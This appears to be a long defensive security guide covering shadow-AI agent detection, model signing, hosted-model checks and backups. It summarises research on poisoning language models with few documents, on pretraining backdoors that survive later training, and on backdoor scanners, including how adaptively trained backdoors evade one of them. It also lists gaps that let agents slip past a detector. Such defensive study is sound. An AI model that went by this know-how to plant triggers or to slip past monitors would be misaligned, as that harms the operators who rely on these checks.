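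Suppose an agent is a script that asks a model what to do and then runs commands, and a second script is the same except that it contacts a public index of software packages instead of a model. A detector that uses only behaviour must give both the same result. If it flags both, the second script is a false alarm, and if it flags neither, it misses the agent.

The proof is simple. Its practical importance depends on how much ordinary software resembles an agent, and a good deal of the software on a developer's computer does. For example, npm install, the standard command for installing JavaScript packages, downloads files over an encrypted connection and runs commands as it goes, and code editors do both throughout the day.

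The argument doesn't rule out every behavioural detector. Models send their replies in small pieces as they generate them, and an agent tends to run its next command soon after a reply ends. A detector that measured this timing might tell real agents from real automation, even though it couldn't separate exact twins. The researchers did not test such a detector.

Identity also has a weakness, since a connection to a model provider could come from a simple chat program that never acts on the computer. Canale and Soulis therefore combine the two kinds of evidence. Agent Detector reports a "probable agent" when a program is communicating with a model and has also started a shell, directly or through another program.

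### The test of Agent Detector

The detector runs once an hour, takes about 0.15 seconds and doesn't read prompts or documents. It compares what it finds with a catalogue of 39 AI tools and 184 entries for AI services. Windows lists each program's connections by IP address, so the detector must work out which service each address belongs to. Some providers, including Anthropic, publish a range of addresses reserved for their service. Others share addresses with unrelated websites through a content-delivery network. For these, the detector checks the DNS cache, where Windows briefly stores the results of recent lookups.

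Canale and Soulis tested it on one Windows 11 laptop with 12 synthetic agents, three AI components that weren't agents, and nine harmless workloads. The agents contacted real AI services with an invalid key, so no model answered. One agent controlled a browser, and the others sent harmless commands to a shell. The three components were an MCP server, a program that loaded software for running models, and a script that called a model but had no tools. Of the harmless workloads, three behaved like the agents, five were ordinary programming tasks such as installing packages, and one was a loop of routine commands that had inherited a setting meant for AI software.

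Each workload ran for eight seconds before a 24-second observation period, during which Agent Detector scanned three times. Three simpler detectors checked the computer about once a second. The researchers ran the whole test five times with a standard user's rights and five times with an administrator's. In the table, a workload counts as flagged by a detector if that detector flagged it in at least three of the five standard-user runs.

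| Detector | What it flags | Agents found (of 12) | Components flagged (of 3) | False alarms (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Programs with the name of a known AI tool | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow behavioural rule | Python and similar programs with a web connection and a shell | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Broad behavioural rule | Any program with a web connection and a shell | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | Combined evidence of identity and behaviour | 12 | 3 | 0 |

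The signature detector was bound to miss every synthetic agent, because none was a known product, but it did find the real AI tools on the laptop. Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and npm install, as the argument implies. They missed the agent that used a local model and the one that controlled a browser instead of a shell. The narrow rule also missed an agent that used a renamed copy of Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript. On the laptop, the broad rule flagged a code editor and the program that draws the Windows desktop.

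Agent Detector's perfect score overstates how well it would do in an office. It found two of the 12 agents in only three of five runs. With administrator rights it found 11 agents, still without a false alarm. The researchers had also corrected the detector after seeing earlier results from the same test. One version raised a false alarm on the loop with the inherited setting, and another missed all four agents whose providers used shared addresses. The results on those five workloads show that the corrections work, but not how the detector would handle cases the researchers hadn't seen. With only 12 agents, the 95% confidence interval for the share it detects runs from 74% to 100%. The number of false alarms from the behavioural rules also depends on how many twins the researchers chose to include.

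Agent Detector failed all three further tests, which covered known weaknesses. It missed an agent that reached its model through an unknown relay, one that ran for five seconds and stopped before the scan, and one inside Windows Subsystem for Linux, a virtual machine for running Linux programs on Windows. The relay agent set off both behavioural rules, so behaviour can still provide leads when the service is unknown, but with more false alarms.

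If an agent keeps one connection open to a provider that uses shared addresses, the detector can no longer identify the service once Windows deletes the lookup from its DNS cache. In a separate experiment, agents stayed connected to four such providers for six minutes, and the detector identified none of the connections after 295 seconds. It could identify OpenAI connections for less than a minute. A scan that runs once an hour would usually miss such an agent. Software that continuously records lookups and new programs could catch both this agent and the five-second one, but a company would have to collect and store far more data.

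The catalogue also needs regular maintenance. An earlier version reported leftovers of GitHub's command-line agent, which nobody had installed on the laptop, because a different GitHub product had started using the same folder.

### How many scans does it take to find an intermittent agent?

Many agents contact their model only now and then. Canale and Soulis tested one that called a model every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds later. They scanned for it 40 times at random intervals and found it 15 times.

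If each scan has a one-in-three chance of finding the agent, the chance that eight independent scans all miss it is (2/3)^8, or about 4%, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 96%. Eight hourly scans take one working day, and the estimate holds only if somebody uses the agent all day. Forty scans give only a rough estimate of the chance per scan, with a 95% confidence interval from 23% to 54%. Over eight scans, that range corresponds to a chance of between 88% and 99.8% of finding the agent at least once.

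The same agent would be harder to find if its provider used shared addresses. The detector would then also need to catch one of the agent's brief shells, which it did in only four of the 40 scans. At that rate, eight independent scans would have about a 57% chance of finding the agent, and less if the DNS lookup had expired.

However, scans may not be independent. In the main test, both the scans and the agent's calls followed a regular schedule. The detector found this agent when its third scan began less than about 26 seconds after the start, and missed it when that scan began up to a second later than that. Repeating the test on the same schedule mostly gave the same result, and the detector missed the agent in all five administrator runs. In an office, an agent that runs from 9:10 to 9:20 every morning will never be running during a scan on the hour. Scanning at random times solves this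 problem.

Random timing doesn't help if the scanner can never detect some agents. Suppose a third of a company's agents show up in every scan and the other two thirds run in virtual machines that the scanner can't inspect. Each scan finds one agent in three, just as before, but repeating it eight times finds no additional agents.

### Estimating how many tools remain unseen

An organisation can estimate how many tools it has missed by comparing two sources. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

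Suppose the payments firm finds 60 unapproved tools in its network logs and 50 in a staff survey, with 30 tools on both lists. The network logs contained 30 of the 50 tools in the survey, or 60%. If they also contained 60% of all the unapproved tools at the firm, the total is 60 / 0.6 = 100. The usual formula gives the same total by multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap, 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. The two lists together contain 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different tools, so about 20 are on neither list.

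This estimate has a large sampling error. The standard formula gives a 95% range of about 84 to 115 tools in total, including 4 to 35 unseen.

The larger risk is that the sources aren't independent. If the firm compared network logs with endpoint scans, both would miss tools on personal phones. The estimate might still be 100 even if staff used another 50 tools on their phones, because neither list would include them. When two sources miss the same tools, the estimate is better read as a minimum. When sources specialise in different tools, the estimate is too high. For example, expense records contain only paid tools, so if the other source finds mostly free ones, the small overlap inflates the estimate.

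Careless matching also inflates the estimate. If five of the 30 shared tools have different names in the two lists and nobody notices, the overlap falls to 25 and the estimated total rises to 120. The firm would also count 85 different tools instead of 80, and would look for 35 unseen tools when the correct estimate was 20. Both lists should cover the same period, because a tool that staff adopted in November can't appear in October's logs.

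### Could unapproved agents multiply?

Canale and Soulis argue that agents could make shadow IT grow much faster than before, because an agent can create scripts, scheduled tasks and MCP servers that nobody approved. Some of these are agents themselves and could create more. The researchers express this as a simple model, in which X is the number of such items in an organisation in a given month:

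X(next month) = (1 − δ + σφ) × X + ρ × A

Here A is the number of employees who use an unapproved agent, and ρ is the number of items each employee creates a month. Every month, the organisation retires or its staff abandon a share δ of the items. A share φ of the items are agents, each of which creates σ new items a month without human involvement.

If σφ is smaller than δ, the total eventually settles at ρN / (δ − σφ) once all N employees use agents. If σφ is larger, the items reproduce faster than the organisation removes them, and the total grows exponentially even if no more employees start using agents.

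In the researchers' illustration, each user creates half an item every month (ρ = 0.5), and existing items produce new ones equal to 10% of the total (σφ = 0.10). If the organisation removes only 5% a month, the total grows by at least 5% a month and doubles in 14 months or less. If it removes 15%, the total levels off at 0.5 / (0.15 − 0.10) = 10 items per employee. That is still ten times the level in their example of traditional shadow IT, so finding and removing items would not be enough without other measures, such as approved alternatives and limits on what agents may do.

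Canale and Soulis chose the model's numbers to show how it behaves, and they know of no measurement of σ, on which the prediction of exponential growth depends. They don't claim that any organisation has crossed the threshold. An equation of this form automatically produces exponential growth, but a real company would run into limits such as computing budgets and a shortage of useful tasks. Staff may also soon stop using tools that took minutes to make. If they abandon most of them within weeks, δ could be high even at a company that never looks for them. An organisation could start to test the model by recording who or what created each item it finds and how long the item stayed in use.

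### Privacy limits on monitoring staff

Most of these methods involve monitoring employees, which data protection law restricts. In a survey for the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, 70% of the public said they would find monitoring by an employer intrusive (ICO, 2023).

UK law allows employers to monitor workers if they have a lawful basis. Consent is rarely suitable, according to the ICO's *Data protection and monitoring workers*, because workers may feel unable to refuse. "Legitimate interests" is more flexible, but the employer must have a legitimate purpose, the monitoring must be necessary for it, and the workers' interests must not outweigh it. The employer must also choose the least intrusive means. The guidance gives the example of a company that turns on webcams because a few remote workers started later than they had recorded. This probably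 breaks the law, since the company could have checked when those workers logged on.

To find shadow AI, the payments firm needs the names of the services and programs staff use, but not the text of their prompts. Reading prompts is far more intrusive, because an employee may have asked a chatbot about an illness or a dispute with a manager. Health information has extra legal protection, and an employer likely to collect it, even by accident, must identify a further legal condition before it starts monitoring. Some controls against data leaks have to inspect content, but the firm could limit those to the systems that hold card data.

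Employers must carry out a data protection impact assessment (a written analysis of the risks to the people affected) before they monitor emails and messages, according to the ICO's *Specific data protection considerations for different ways or methods of monitoring workers*. Canale and Soulis advise organisations to assume they need one for hourly endpoint scans too. Even a scan that records only tool names builds up a timeline of when each person uses an agent, so the firm has to decide how long to keep the results and who may search them. Canale and Soulis add that employers in France must tell staff about such a system in advance, and that those with at least 50 employees must also consult the works council, which represents staff.

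### Informing users or blocking tools

When Agent Detector finds an unapproved tool, it shows the user a notice with the tool's name, a link to the company's AI policy and a contact address. The user has to tick a box to close the notice, which returns after every scan until the tool is gone. Canale and Soulis chose this over blocking because they expect most users to be acting in good faith, often without knowing a policy exists. They also expect blocking to push some people towards personal devices. Other security software can block a program if the company decides it must.

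By contrast, Microsoft's deployment guidance for local-agent discovery states that "end users are not notified or affected". An employer can still meet its legal duty by telling all staff about the scans beforehand, but employees aren't told that a tool is unapproved when the scan finds it. Microsoft also lets administrators block the common ways of running OpenClaw.

Notices have weaknesses too. People who see the same window every hour may stop reading it. A record that somebody ticked the box doesn't prove that they did, because any program running under their account could create it. The notice appears only after the scan, when the agent may already have sent data out. The researchers tested whether their software could detect agents but not whether notices changed employees' behaviour, so the main argument for informing people is still untested.

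An organisation can combine the two approaches. The payments firm could block known malicious tools everywhere, block all unapproved agents on the few computers that handle card data, and use notices for the rest. It couldn't block every AI tool, a limit the NCSC's David Chismon acknowledged when the agency advised organisations to reduce shadow AI rather than try to eliminate it (Infosecurity Magazine).

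### What to do with a tool once it is found

The firm should first find out what data the tool has received, which credentials it holds and who depends on it. If the tool can reach card data or a production system, the firm should cut off that access immediately and decide later what to do with the tool. Otherwise, it has time to talk to the users before switching anything off. Canale and Soulis cite a study of 27 shadow IT systems, which organisations phased out, replaced or kept, under the management of the IT department or the business unit that used them.

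Approval is appropriate when a tool meets a real need at an acceptable risk. Suppose an analyst at the payments firm wrote an agent that checks invoices. The firm could keep the agent but move its code to a company repository, replace the analyst's personal access key with one that has fewer permissions, and name an owner and a deputy. The agent would then need an AIBOM like any other system.

Replacement suits a tool that meets a real need in an unsafe way, such as the sales manager's transcription service. The firm would offer an approved service, move the transcripts it needs to keep, and ask the old provider to delete its copies. It would also revoke the old service's access to calendars, because cancelling the subscription may not end that access.

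The firm should remove other tools. To retire an agent on a forgotten test server, it has to delete the program and disable the agent's scheduled tasks and keys. Otherwise, it may leave a working key behind, as LiteLLM did. A later scan can confirm that the agent hasn't come back.

Finding shadow AI may also point to a fault in the company's own processes. NCSC lists slow or ineffective request systems among the causes of shadow IT and recommends a quick, simple way to ask for new services. If three departments have each bought their own transcription tool, the company should probably provide one.

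Finally, the firm updates the inventory. Newly approved tools get a full entry, as do systems that were already approved but never recorded. Retired and rejected tools need a short entry with the date and the reason. Otherwise, the next scan that finds the same tool will flag it as unmatched, and somebody will have to investigate it again.

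## How can an operator tell whether a model is in a good state?

An operator who calls a model "good" may mean that nobody has changed the file, that the file came from the named producer, or that the model behaves acceptably. A hash supports the first claim and a digital signature supports the second. Neither is evidence that the model behaves acceptably, because an attacker can poison the training data before anyone hashes or signs the finished file.

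### Is the file unchanged?

The payments firm checks its copy of the open model it used to build its fraud model by computing the file's hash and comparing it with the one the publisher released. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces 64 characters whatever the file's size, and nobody has publicly shown how to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the hashes match, the firm has the same file the publisher hashed.

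The firm also needs a trustworthy source for the expected hash. If the publisher lists it on the download page, an attacker who controls that page can replace both the file and the hash. The firm should copy the hash into its AIBOM when it approves the model and check later copies against that record. It should also sign the AIBOM, because Radanliev and colleagues warn that attackers can falsify an unsigned one without detection. ETSI requires developers to release hashes for model components they make available to others.

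A match shows only that the file was intact at the time of the check, so the firm should repeat the check whenever a server loads the model. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) measured how long this takes for a 140 GB file, about the size of a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). The download took 37 minutes. Hashing the file as it arrived added less than 0.1% to that time, while reading it again afterwards to hash it brought the total to 57 minutes.

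### Did it come from the stated producer?

A digital signature links a file to the holder of a private key. The producer keeps this key secret and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. Only the private key can create a valid signature, so an attacker who replaces a signed model can easily compute a new hash but can't sign the replacement as the producer without stealing the key or taking over the producer's signing system.

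A model usually consists of several files, such as the weights, the settings and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that covers all of them with one signature. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published it in 2025. It works as follows:

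1. The signing program computes a hash of every file.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list, called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the producer's private key.
4. It saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, so the model's own files stay as they were.

To verify the model, the firm's software recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature. If someone has altered a listed file, its hash no longer matches. If they have also altered the manifest, the signature check fails.

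A private key that a producer uses for years is a target for thieves. With Sigstore, a free set of signing tools, the training job instead proves its identity and receives a certificate that is valid only long enough to sign one model, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. Sigstore stores the certificate and signature in a public log, where the company can notice if an insider has signed a model in its name. The company has to specify whose signature it expects, since an attacker can also get a valid certificate under a different identity.

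Some large publishers have adopted the format. NVIDIA signs every model it hosts in its NGC catalogue. OpenSSF has worked with Google's model-sharing site, Kaggle, on a prototype that signs models automatically when authors upload them.

Users have been slower to check signatures. OpenSSF recommends verifying a model when someone uploads it to a sharing site, selects it for an application or builds another model from it. Yet Kliukovkin found in July 2026 that operators still had to configure these checks by hand. In the most common Kubernetes setup, a server downloads the weights from a storage address each time it starts, and no software verifies them.

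Kliukovkin has proposed building a signature check into KServe, a widely used program for running models on Kubernetes. In strict mode, KServe would not start a model whose signature was invalid or missing. If it accepted models without signatures, an attacker who controlled the storage could bypass the check by deleting the signature. The drawback of strict mode is that the same attacker could stop the service from starting.

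### What can pass both checks?

As with the malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026, a valid signature doesn't show that a model is safe, and it may not even show that it is the right model. Kliukovkin notes that an attacker who controls the storage can substitute an older version with a known weakness, because the producer's signature on that version is still valid. The firm can prevent this by specifying the model's name and version as well as the signer.

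Signatures also protect only the files they cover. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that producers commonly sign the weights or the packaged software but leave prompt templates and settings unsigned, because they expect users to edit them. An attacker can then change how the system behaves without altering a signed file. The attack in that paper fails if the producer signs the whole release and the operator verifies all of it when the model runs.

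| What the attacker did | Do the weights match the hash in the AIBOM? | Is the signature valid? | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered the weights in storage | No | No | Either check |
| Substituted an older signed version | No | Yes | The hash, or a rule that names the version |
| Edited a template that nobody signed | Yes | Yes | A signature over the whole release |
| Poisoned the training data | Yes | Yes | Possibly a behavioural test or a backdoor scan |

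Google (2025), which helped to develop model signing, acknowledges the main assumption behind the signing guarantee, that nobody has compromised the infrastructure on which the producer trained the model.

### Compressed copies of signed models

Organisations that run open models on their own computers often use a quantised copy, which is compressed by storing each weight with fewer bits. A third party usually makes the copy, so the original producer's signature doesn't apply to it. Liu and Tsai (2026) explain in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a signature from the third party shows who made the copy but doesn't rule out a backdoor, because someone who planted one during compression could also sign the result.

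A user could instead repeat the compression and compare hashes. This works only with the same settings and software environment, because small differences in how computers round numbers can change the output. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of compressed models on Hugging Face in August 2026. None recorded the full build environment, so none met their standard for independent verification. The file format they studied, GGUF, has no field for that information.

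Liu and Tsai could often recover the missing details. In a trial on four repositories, the published information wasn't enough to reproduce any of the files in a common 4-bit format. When they supplied two missing settings, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on an ordinary PC processor. The payments firm can avoid the problem by downloading the signed original, compressing it in-house and recording the hash of the result. If the original already has a backdoor, the firm's compressed copy may have it too.

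### What signed training records add

A training attestation is a signed statement of how a model was trained. It can include hashes of the base model, training data and code, as well as the settings and the time. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, Sharif proposes an unbroken chain of these statements from the training data to the model's answers. Sharif notes that signing model files doesn't record where the training data came from. Maruseac and colleagues described adding that information to OMS as future work.

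Like an AIBOM, the attestation is mainly useful after someone discovers a problem. If somebody tampered with a public dataset for a few days, the dataset's hash in the attestation shows whether the firm's model was trained on a tampered copy. For public training data, ETSI recommends recording at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection, so that developers can tell whether a reported attack affected them.

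An attestation can't reveal poisoning that nobody has discovered, because it lists the poisoned dataset like any other. It can also be false if an attacker controls the system that writes it. Liu and Tsai describe a partial remedy, a trusted execution environment, in which the hardware signs a record of which program ran on which inputs. The record is then harder to forge, but the inputs could still be poisoned.

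### How much poisoned data does an attack need?

Earlier research on poisoning assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be impractical for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

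The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Models normally received 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text per parameter, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, and trained three models for each of the 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents.

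The planted behaviour was narrow. The model was supposed to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but 100 were not enough. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

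This makes poisoned data very hard to find by spot checks. The largest models trained on about 260 billion tokens. If the average document had 1,000 tokens, that would be 260 million documents, of which about one in a million was poisoned. Someone who read 10,000 random documents would have about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

Anthropic says it is unclear whether this pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and that earlier research found it harder to plant backdoors that write vulnerable code or bypass safety rules. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data, not writing 250 of them. The team did find the same pattern in smaller experiments on fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), including one where the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests.

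Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in initial training survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that they did in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, even though the later training used only clean data. But poisoned data made up 0.1% of the initial training data, about 600 times the share in Souly and colleagues' largest models, so the two results together don't show that 250 documents would be enough to compromise a finished assistant.

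### Behavioural acceptance tests

An acceptance test is a set of inputs with pass criteria that an operator runs before putting a model into service. ETSI requires developers and operators to re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use, so they can't rely only on the publisher's results.

The payments firm could test the fraud model on several thousand past payments with known outcomes, and set limits on missed frauds and false alarms. It could check that the chatbot follows the refund policy in its answers, ignores instructions hidden in a retrieved page, and calls only permitted tools. The chatbot tests should run on the whole system, since a sound model can still fail with the wrong prompt or index.

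The number of tests determines how rare a fault the firm can expect to find. If a fault occurs in 1% of cases, the chance that n independent tests all miss it is 0.99ⁿ, so the firm needs 299 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A fault that occurs in one case in 1,000 requires 2,995 tests for the same chance.

These figures assume that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the firm writes 30 questions and words each one ten ways, it has 300 tests, but a model that answers one version correctly will probably answer the others correctly too. In the worst case, the 300 tests are no better than 30 independent ones, which have a 26% chance of revealing a fault that occurs 1% of the time.

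Backdoors are a more serious problem for this method because the tests probably don't contain the trigger. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the poisoned models showed the planted behaviour in at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger, and in 0.0% of samples on a set of ordinary command-line tasks. Even at a rate of 0.06%, the firm would need about 5,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, and if the rate were zero, no number of tests would reveal it.

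Guessing the trigger is not practical either. One small model in a recent study had a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ four-token phrases. Trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 185 years. Acceptance tests are therefore much better at finding a wrong file, a broken setting or crude tampering than at finding a carefully hidden backdoor.

The tests are AI assets too. An attacker who can edit the expected answers can make a bad model pass, so the firm should hash the test set and restrict access to it. It should also keep some tests private, because an attacker who knows every test can tamper with the model so that it still passes. After deployment, the firm can check its logs for unusual behaviour, as ETSI recommends, since real inputs may contain a trigger that the tests lacked.

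### Scanning open models for backdoors

Backdoor scanners try to find the trigger without guessing at random. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes one that uses the fact that poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that created their backdoor. The scanner feeds the model the special markers that normally structure a chat, and a poisoned model may respond by reproducing parts of those examples. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), the paper on the method, found that this could often recover complete examples, including the trigger.

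The scanner then searches the recovered text for phrases that affect the model as a trigger would. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the input. If the backdoor always produces the same response, the trigger also makes the output much less varied. Part of a trigger can often activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Khilar (2026) notes in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%) with no false alarms. The absence of false alarms is stronger evidence if the test included more clean models. A scanner that wrongly flags 5% of clean models would still have about a one-in-three chance of producing no false alarms on 20 of them.

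False alarms matter because backdoors are probably rare. Suppose a company scans 1,000 models, one of which has a backdoor. A scanner with an 88% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would probably find that model but would also flag about 50 clean ones. The company would have to investigate each flagged model, for example by testing whether the suspected trigger changes its behaviour.

Microsoft's method works best when the backdoor always produces the same response, and has more difficulty with varied output, such as different pieces of insecure code. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a different method, which looks for inputs close to the trigger. When a model's trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment", this method ranked phrases such as "deploy" first. None of these phrases activated the backdoor, but they would give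 an investigator a useful clue.

Khilar's method checks a suspect model without running it. It subtracts the weights of a trusted base model from those of the suspect to see what fine-tuning changed. For every token in the vocabulary, it measures how strongly these changes affect the way the model processes that token, then compares the score with those from several clean models built from the same base. A token with an unusually high score may be part of a trigger.

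In the main test, which used two kinds of small model, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in all 14 backdoored models. In a separate test for false alarms, the method wrongly flagged two of six clean models. After Khilar corrected for differences in how much training had changed each model, the method flagged none of the clean models and still detected every backdoor.

The method failed against attackers who knew how it worked. Khilar trained backdoored models to keep the telltale score low, and the scan no longer ranked a trigger token first in any of them. The backdoors still worked every time, and the models were as accurate as before on ordinary inputs. The method could also miss a backdoor that the payments firm's fraud model had inherited from the base model, because the backdoor would be in both sets of weights and the subtraction would largely remove the evidence.

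A scan that finds nothing doesn't prove that a model is clean. Results from small models may not carry over to large ones. Khilar cites research on a different weight-based detector whose score fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion (0.5 is no better than chance). Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that someone who directly constructs the weights of certain networks can plant a backdoor that no efficient method can detect, though those proofs may not apply to an attacker who can only poison the training data.

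### Checking hosted models

The payments firm cannot hash or scan the hosted model behind its chatbot. It can request a specific version, such as one with a release date in its name, instead of an alias that always points to the newest one. This practice, called version pinning, prevents planned upgrades from reaching the chatbot before the firm has tested them. ETSI recommends that developers help operators assess model changes, for example through versioned interfaces and early access.

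Pinning a model version still requires trusting the provider. A provider can keep the version name while it compresses the weights, changes its serving software or adds a filter. Mistakes can also change the output. In September 2025, Anthropic published an analysis of three faults that had degraded Claude's answers over the previous weeks. One fault sent requests to the wrong kind of server and, in its worst hour, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Pinning that version did not protect customers. Sharif's draft proposes that the provider sign each answer and tie it to a model version, but according to the draft, no production system does this.

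The firm can look for silent changes by repeating the same tests. Because a model's answers vary, it has to compare pass rates rather than individual answers. Suppose the chatbot passes 90% of its tests when the firm approves it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 85%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the firm needs about 680 independent tests each time. To detect a fall to 89%, it needs nearly 15,000.

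Comparing the text of answers can be more efficient than marking them right or wrong. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from commercial services with answers from the original weights of open models, using a statistical test of whether two collections of text could plausibly have come from the same model. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median chance of 77.4% of detecting the changes tried, such as compression or further training. Of the 31 services tested that offered Meta's Llama models in 2024, 11 gave answers that differed measurably from those of the original weights.

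A firm using a closed model doesn't have the original weights, so it can only compare the service's current answers with those it collected earlier. This test can show that the service has changed, but not that it was sound at the start. A difference may be harmless or even an improvement, so the firm would follow it up with acceptance tests. Frequent testing also produces false alarms, about 18 a year for a daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate if nothing changed.

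A backdoored replacement could also pass if it behaved like the original on every test prompt. A dishonest provider might recognise the test prompts and send them to the original model. The firm can make test prompts harder to recognise by mixing new ones into its ordinary traffic, but the provider might still identify them.

### "Known good" as a dated judgement

No available check proves that a model will always behave well. A "known good state" should therefore mean that the organisation judged the system fit for use on a specific date, based on evidence it has kept. That evidence should include hashes and signatures, training records, and the results of tests and scans. The organisation should also record who made the decision and what it couldn't check, such as the weights of a hosted model.

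Suppose the payments firm approves version 4.2 of its fraud model on 12 June 2026. The hashes match, the base model's signature is valid, the model passes 3,000 acceptance tests, and a scan finds nothing. In September, researchers report a backdoor in the base model. The files haven't changed since June and still pass the hash and signature checks, but the firm's AIBOM shows that version 4.2 derives from that base model. The firm therefore withdraws the June approval and marks every restore point that contains version 4.2 as suspect.

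## What has to be backed up, and for how long?

After withdrawing version 4.2 of its fraud model, the payments firm needs an earlier version to return to. It has one only if it saved everything that version needed to run and hasn't deleted the copy.

A backup of the fraud model has to include its weights, the code that prepares the payment data, and the threshold that decides which scores the service flags. If engineers restore version 4.1 of the model but keep the threshold they chose for version 4.2, the service may flag far too many payments even though every weight is correct. For the support chatbot, which uses a hosted model, the firm has to save its own prompts, documents and settings.

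### What four kinds of AI system need to keep

In the UK implementation guide, Sotiropoulos lists backups for four example systems. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training, and embeddings are the lists of numbers in a retrieval index.

| System | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Chatbot built on a hosted model | System prompts, prompt templates, retrieval documents and their embeddings, details of access to the model, other settings |
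| Fraud detector built from an open model | Latest clean dataset, model versions |
| Platform that trains a language model and sells access to it | Model versions, weight files, fine-tuning checkpoints, training datasets, settings |
| Open-access model from a small organisation | Model versions, training datasets |

These lists should also include copies of software packages. Elsewhere in the guide, Sotiropoulos recommends that the chatbot and fraud detector install software from an internal mirror (the company's own copy of a public package registry), and that the open-access developer keep a copy of the packages for each release. A lock file alone isn't enough, because the public registry may have withdrawn a listed version by the time the firm needs it.

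For the fraud detector, the firm should keep more than the latest clean dataset, since that dataset may have a fault nobody has found yet. For the chatbot, the firm should record the provider, the account and the model version, but it shouldn't plan to reuse an old access key that an attacker may have copied.

For agents, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests also saving the previous configuration, the versions of the agent's tools and their interfaces, and a record of which software versions can read its stored memory. Without that record, an engineer might restore last month's agent and find that it can't read memory saved since then. A backup can't reverse what an agent has done outside the system, such as sending an email, so the paper recommends identifying irreversible actions before enabling an update and controlling them more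 strictly.

### Why the parts have to match

A restored index won't work properly with a different embedding model. Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, indexed a million items with one model and searched them with queries encoded by a newer one. On three text collections, recall (the share of the correct top ten results that the search found) was 59% to 72% of that of an index rebuilt for the newer model. It was 64% on images, and only 21% when the older text model was of a much simpler kind.

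A mismatched search may give no error message, so staff might blame the language model for the chatbot's wrong answers.

Vejendla's remedy is an adapter, a small program that converts the new model's numbers into the old model's format. It recovered 95% to 99% of the recall in most tests. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues got much worse results in *When the Bill Falls* (2026). In one typical upgrade, the best of five kinds of adapter reached 64% of the new model's recall, while the old model searching its own index reached about 95%. Vejendla counted a result as correct if the new model would have found it, whereas Zhao and colleagues used judgements of which documents were relevant. Vejendla's text queries were also documents much like those in the index, which may have made the adapter's task easier. After an attack, restoring the embedding model that built the index or encoding all the documents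 again is safer than using an adapter.

Encoding the help pages again requires their original text, so the firm should save the text as well as the embeddings. A few thousand pages would probably take minutes to encode, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that hundreds of millions of documents would take days on specialised chips. If the embedding model is open, the firm can avoid encoding the pages again by also keeping a copy of the model.

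The firm can keep matched sets without copying everything each night. It can store each file once and define a restore point as a short, signed list of the hashes and versions of the components that ran together, with the results of the tests they passed. If only the index changes on Tuesday, Tuesday's restore point adds one new index and refers to the existing copies of everything else.

### How large are the copies?

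Developers commonly store each weight as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes. A checkpoint for resuming training is much larger because it also holds the state of the optimiser, the program that adjusts the weights. According to *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a common method needs 14 bytes per parameter: two for the 16-bit weight, four for a more precise copy of it, and four for each of two running averages that guide the adjustments.

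| What is saved | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt of 1,000 words | 1,000 × about 6 bytes | 6 KB |
| Embeddings of a million passages, 768 numbers each | 1 million × 768 × 4 bytes | 3.1 GB |
| Weights of a model with 70 billion parameters | 70 billion × 2 bytes | 140 GB |
| Checkpoint from which its training can resume | 70 billion × 14 bytes | 980 GB |

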